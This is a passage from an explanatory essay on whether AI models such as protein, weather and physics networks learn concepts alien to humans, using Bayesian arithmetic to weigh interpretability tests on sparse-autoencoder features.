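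Some models, including GraphCast and AlphaZero, already outperform the best human methods or players at their task. AlphaZero is the more encouraging example, because the unfamiliar concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from it were partly learnable. But they kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so the result doesn't represent all of AlphaZero's concepts.

A cyclone feature cannot explain why GraphCast outperforms conventional weather models, because those models also produce cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that studying how GraphCast's features interact might reveal physical pathways that are new to science and that explain why such models work so well. If these pathways exist, unfamiliar concepts should be found there, and the work on named weather systems does not cover them.

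Even strong models may lack some alien concepts because those concepts take too much computation to use. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that nobody would use quantum mechanics to calculate the path of a cannonball, because classical mechanics gives a good enough answer with far less work. A network of limited size is under similar pressure to use concepts that need little computation. But the essay predicts that this pressure will weaken as systems grow, and a more advanced concept sometimes makes a problem easier to solve. AISafety.info points out that there are no data on generally superhuman systems.

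### How much a successful search can change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to check how far a result should move someone's opinion. For two hypotheses,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | first hypothesis) ÷ P(result | second hypothesis)

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a protein model: nearly all of its concepts are familiar, or it has a familiar core and a large alien remainder. If researchers search for contacts, they should nearly always find them under the first hypothesis, say with a probability of 0.95. The probability is the same under the second, because contacts belong to the familiar core. Finding them therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds between the hypotheses. Successful searches for helices, zinc fingers and binding sites would not change the odds either, if each was equally likely under both hypotheses.

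The search does count against a third hypothesis, that the model contains almost no familiar concepts. Suppose that this would give the search only a 0.10 chance of success, and that all three hypotheses start out equally likely:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that the search succeeds | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all concepts familiar | 33.3% | 0.95 | 47.5% |
| Familiar core, large alien remainder | 33.3% | 0.95 | 47.5% |
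| Almost no familiar concepts | 33.3% | 0.10 | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A single successful search makes the most extreme view unlikely, but further successes of the same kind cannot help us choose between the remaining two.

A test on randomly drawn features could distinguish between nearly all concepts being familiar and there being a large alien remainder. Suppose that specialists can learn to predict 95% of features in the first case and 40% in the second. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of "nearly all familiar" by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Each failure divides them by 0.60/0.05 = 12. If the specialists succeed with nine features out of ten, the odds shift by a factor of about 200 towards "nearly all familiar". If they succeed with only six, the odds shift by a factor of about 115 in the opposite direction. Testing ten randomly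 chosen features would therefore be more informative than any number of searches for concepts that we would expect to find in either case.

This calculation assumes that every feature is one of the model's concepts, which is doubtful for SAE features. If 30% of them are artefacts that nobody could learn to predict, the chance of success falls to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28 under the second. A success still multiplies the odds by about 2.4, but a failure now divides them by only 0.72/0.335, or about 2.1, because artefacts cause failures under both hypotheses. Six successes out of ten would then favour "nearly all familiar" by about 8 to 1. Since the share of artefacts can change which hypothesis the same result favours, researchers would have to estimate that share before interpreting the failures.

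Simon and Zou's work with Claude comes closest to this test so far. Claude's descriptions were about as accurate for unmatched features as for matched ones. Despite its limits, this result is much more relevant than the 143 matched concepts to whether some of the remaining features are alien to us.

Boge describes a particle physics experiment that offers another way to look for a remainder. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognize simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. They then removed a familiar quantity, the mass that physicists reconstruct from the particle's decay products, by weighting each collision by the inverse of the number of collisions with a similar mass. This flattened the peak that normally reveals a particle. In one version of the simulation, this alone reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network was reduced to guessing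 only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the products flew apart.

If the network had relied on anything beyond these two human-recognizable quantities, it should still have done better than chance after the researchers removed them. It did not, which is direct evidence against the network having used other concepts that humans wouldn't recognize. But the researchers also wrote the simulation, and it may have contained nothing else that could distinguish the collisions. The same result with data from nature would be much stronger evidence.

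### Most concepts, or some important ones

The *strong worry*, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument, is that most of a model's concepts are alien, while the *weak worry* is that some important ones are.

For protein models, the evidence against the strong worry is fairly good. The worry rested mainly on premise 3, which is not true in general, and most of the features that Simon and Zou sampled could be described, whether or not they had a label. The evidence is weaker for genome models, because nobody has described a random sample of Evo 2's features in the same way. The weather and fluid studies add little, because people had shaped their data so heavily.

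These findings leave the weak worry largely unanswered. Suppose 2% of a model's features are alien, or about 205 in a dictionary of 10,240. A random sample of ten would miss all of them 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and researchers would need to draw 149 features for a 95% chance of including at least one alien feature. They would then have to distinguish it from an artefact or unfamiliar biology. A sample large enough to settle the strong worry can therefore be much too small to settle the weak one.

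A count of features also doesn't measure their importance. Nainani and colleagues could name only a minority of the features that mattered most for one contact prediction. The unnamed features may well be ordinary, but the result shows that familiar labels can cover a good part of a dictionary and still leave most of a particular calculation unexplained. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sees this as the practical danger in more general systems, because an inspector might recognize nearly every concept in a network and still misunderstand a decision that depended on one of the few they didn't recognize.
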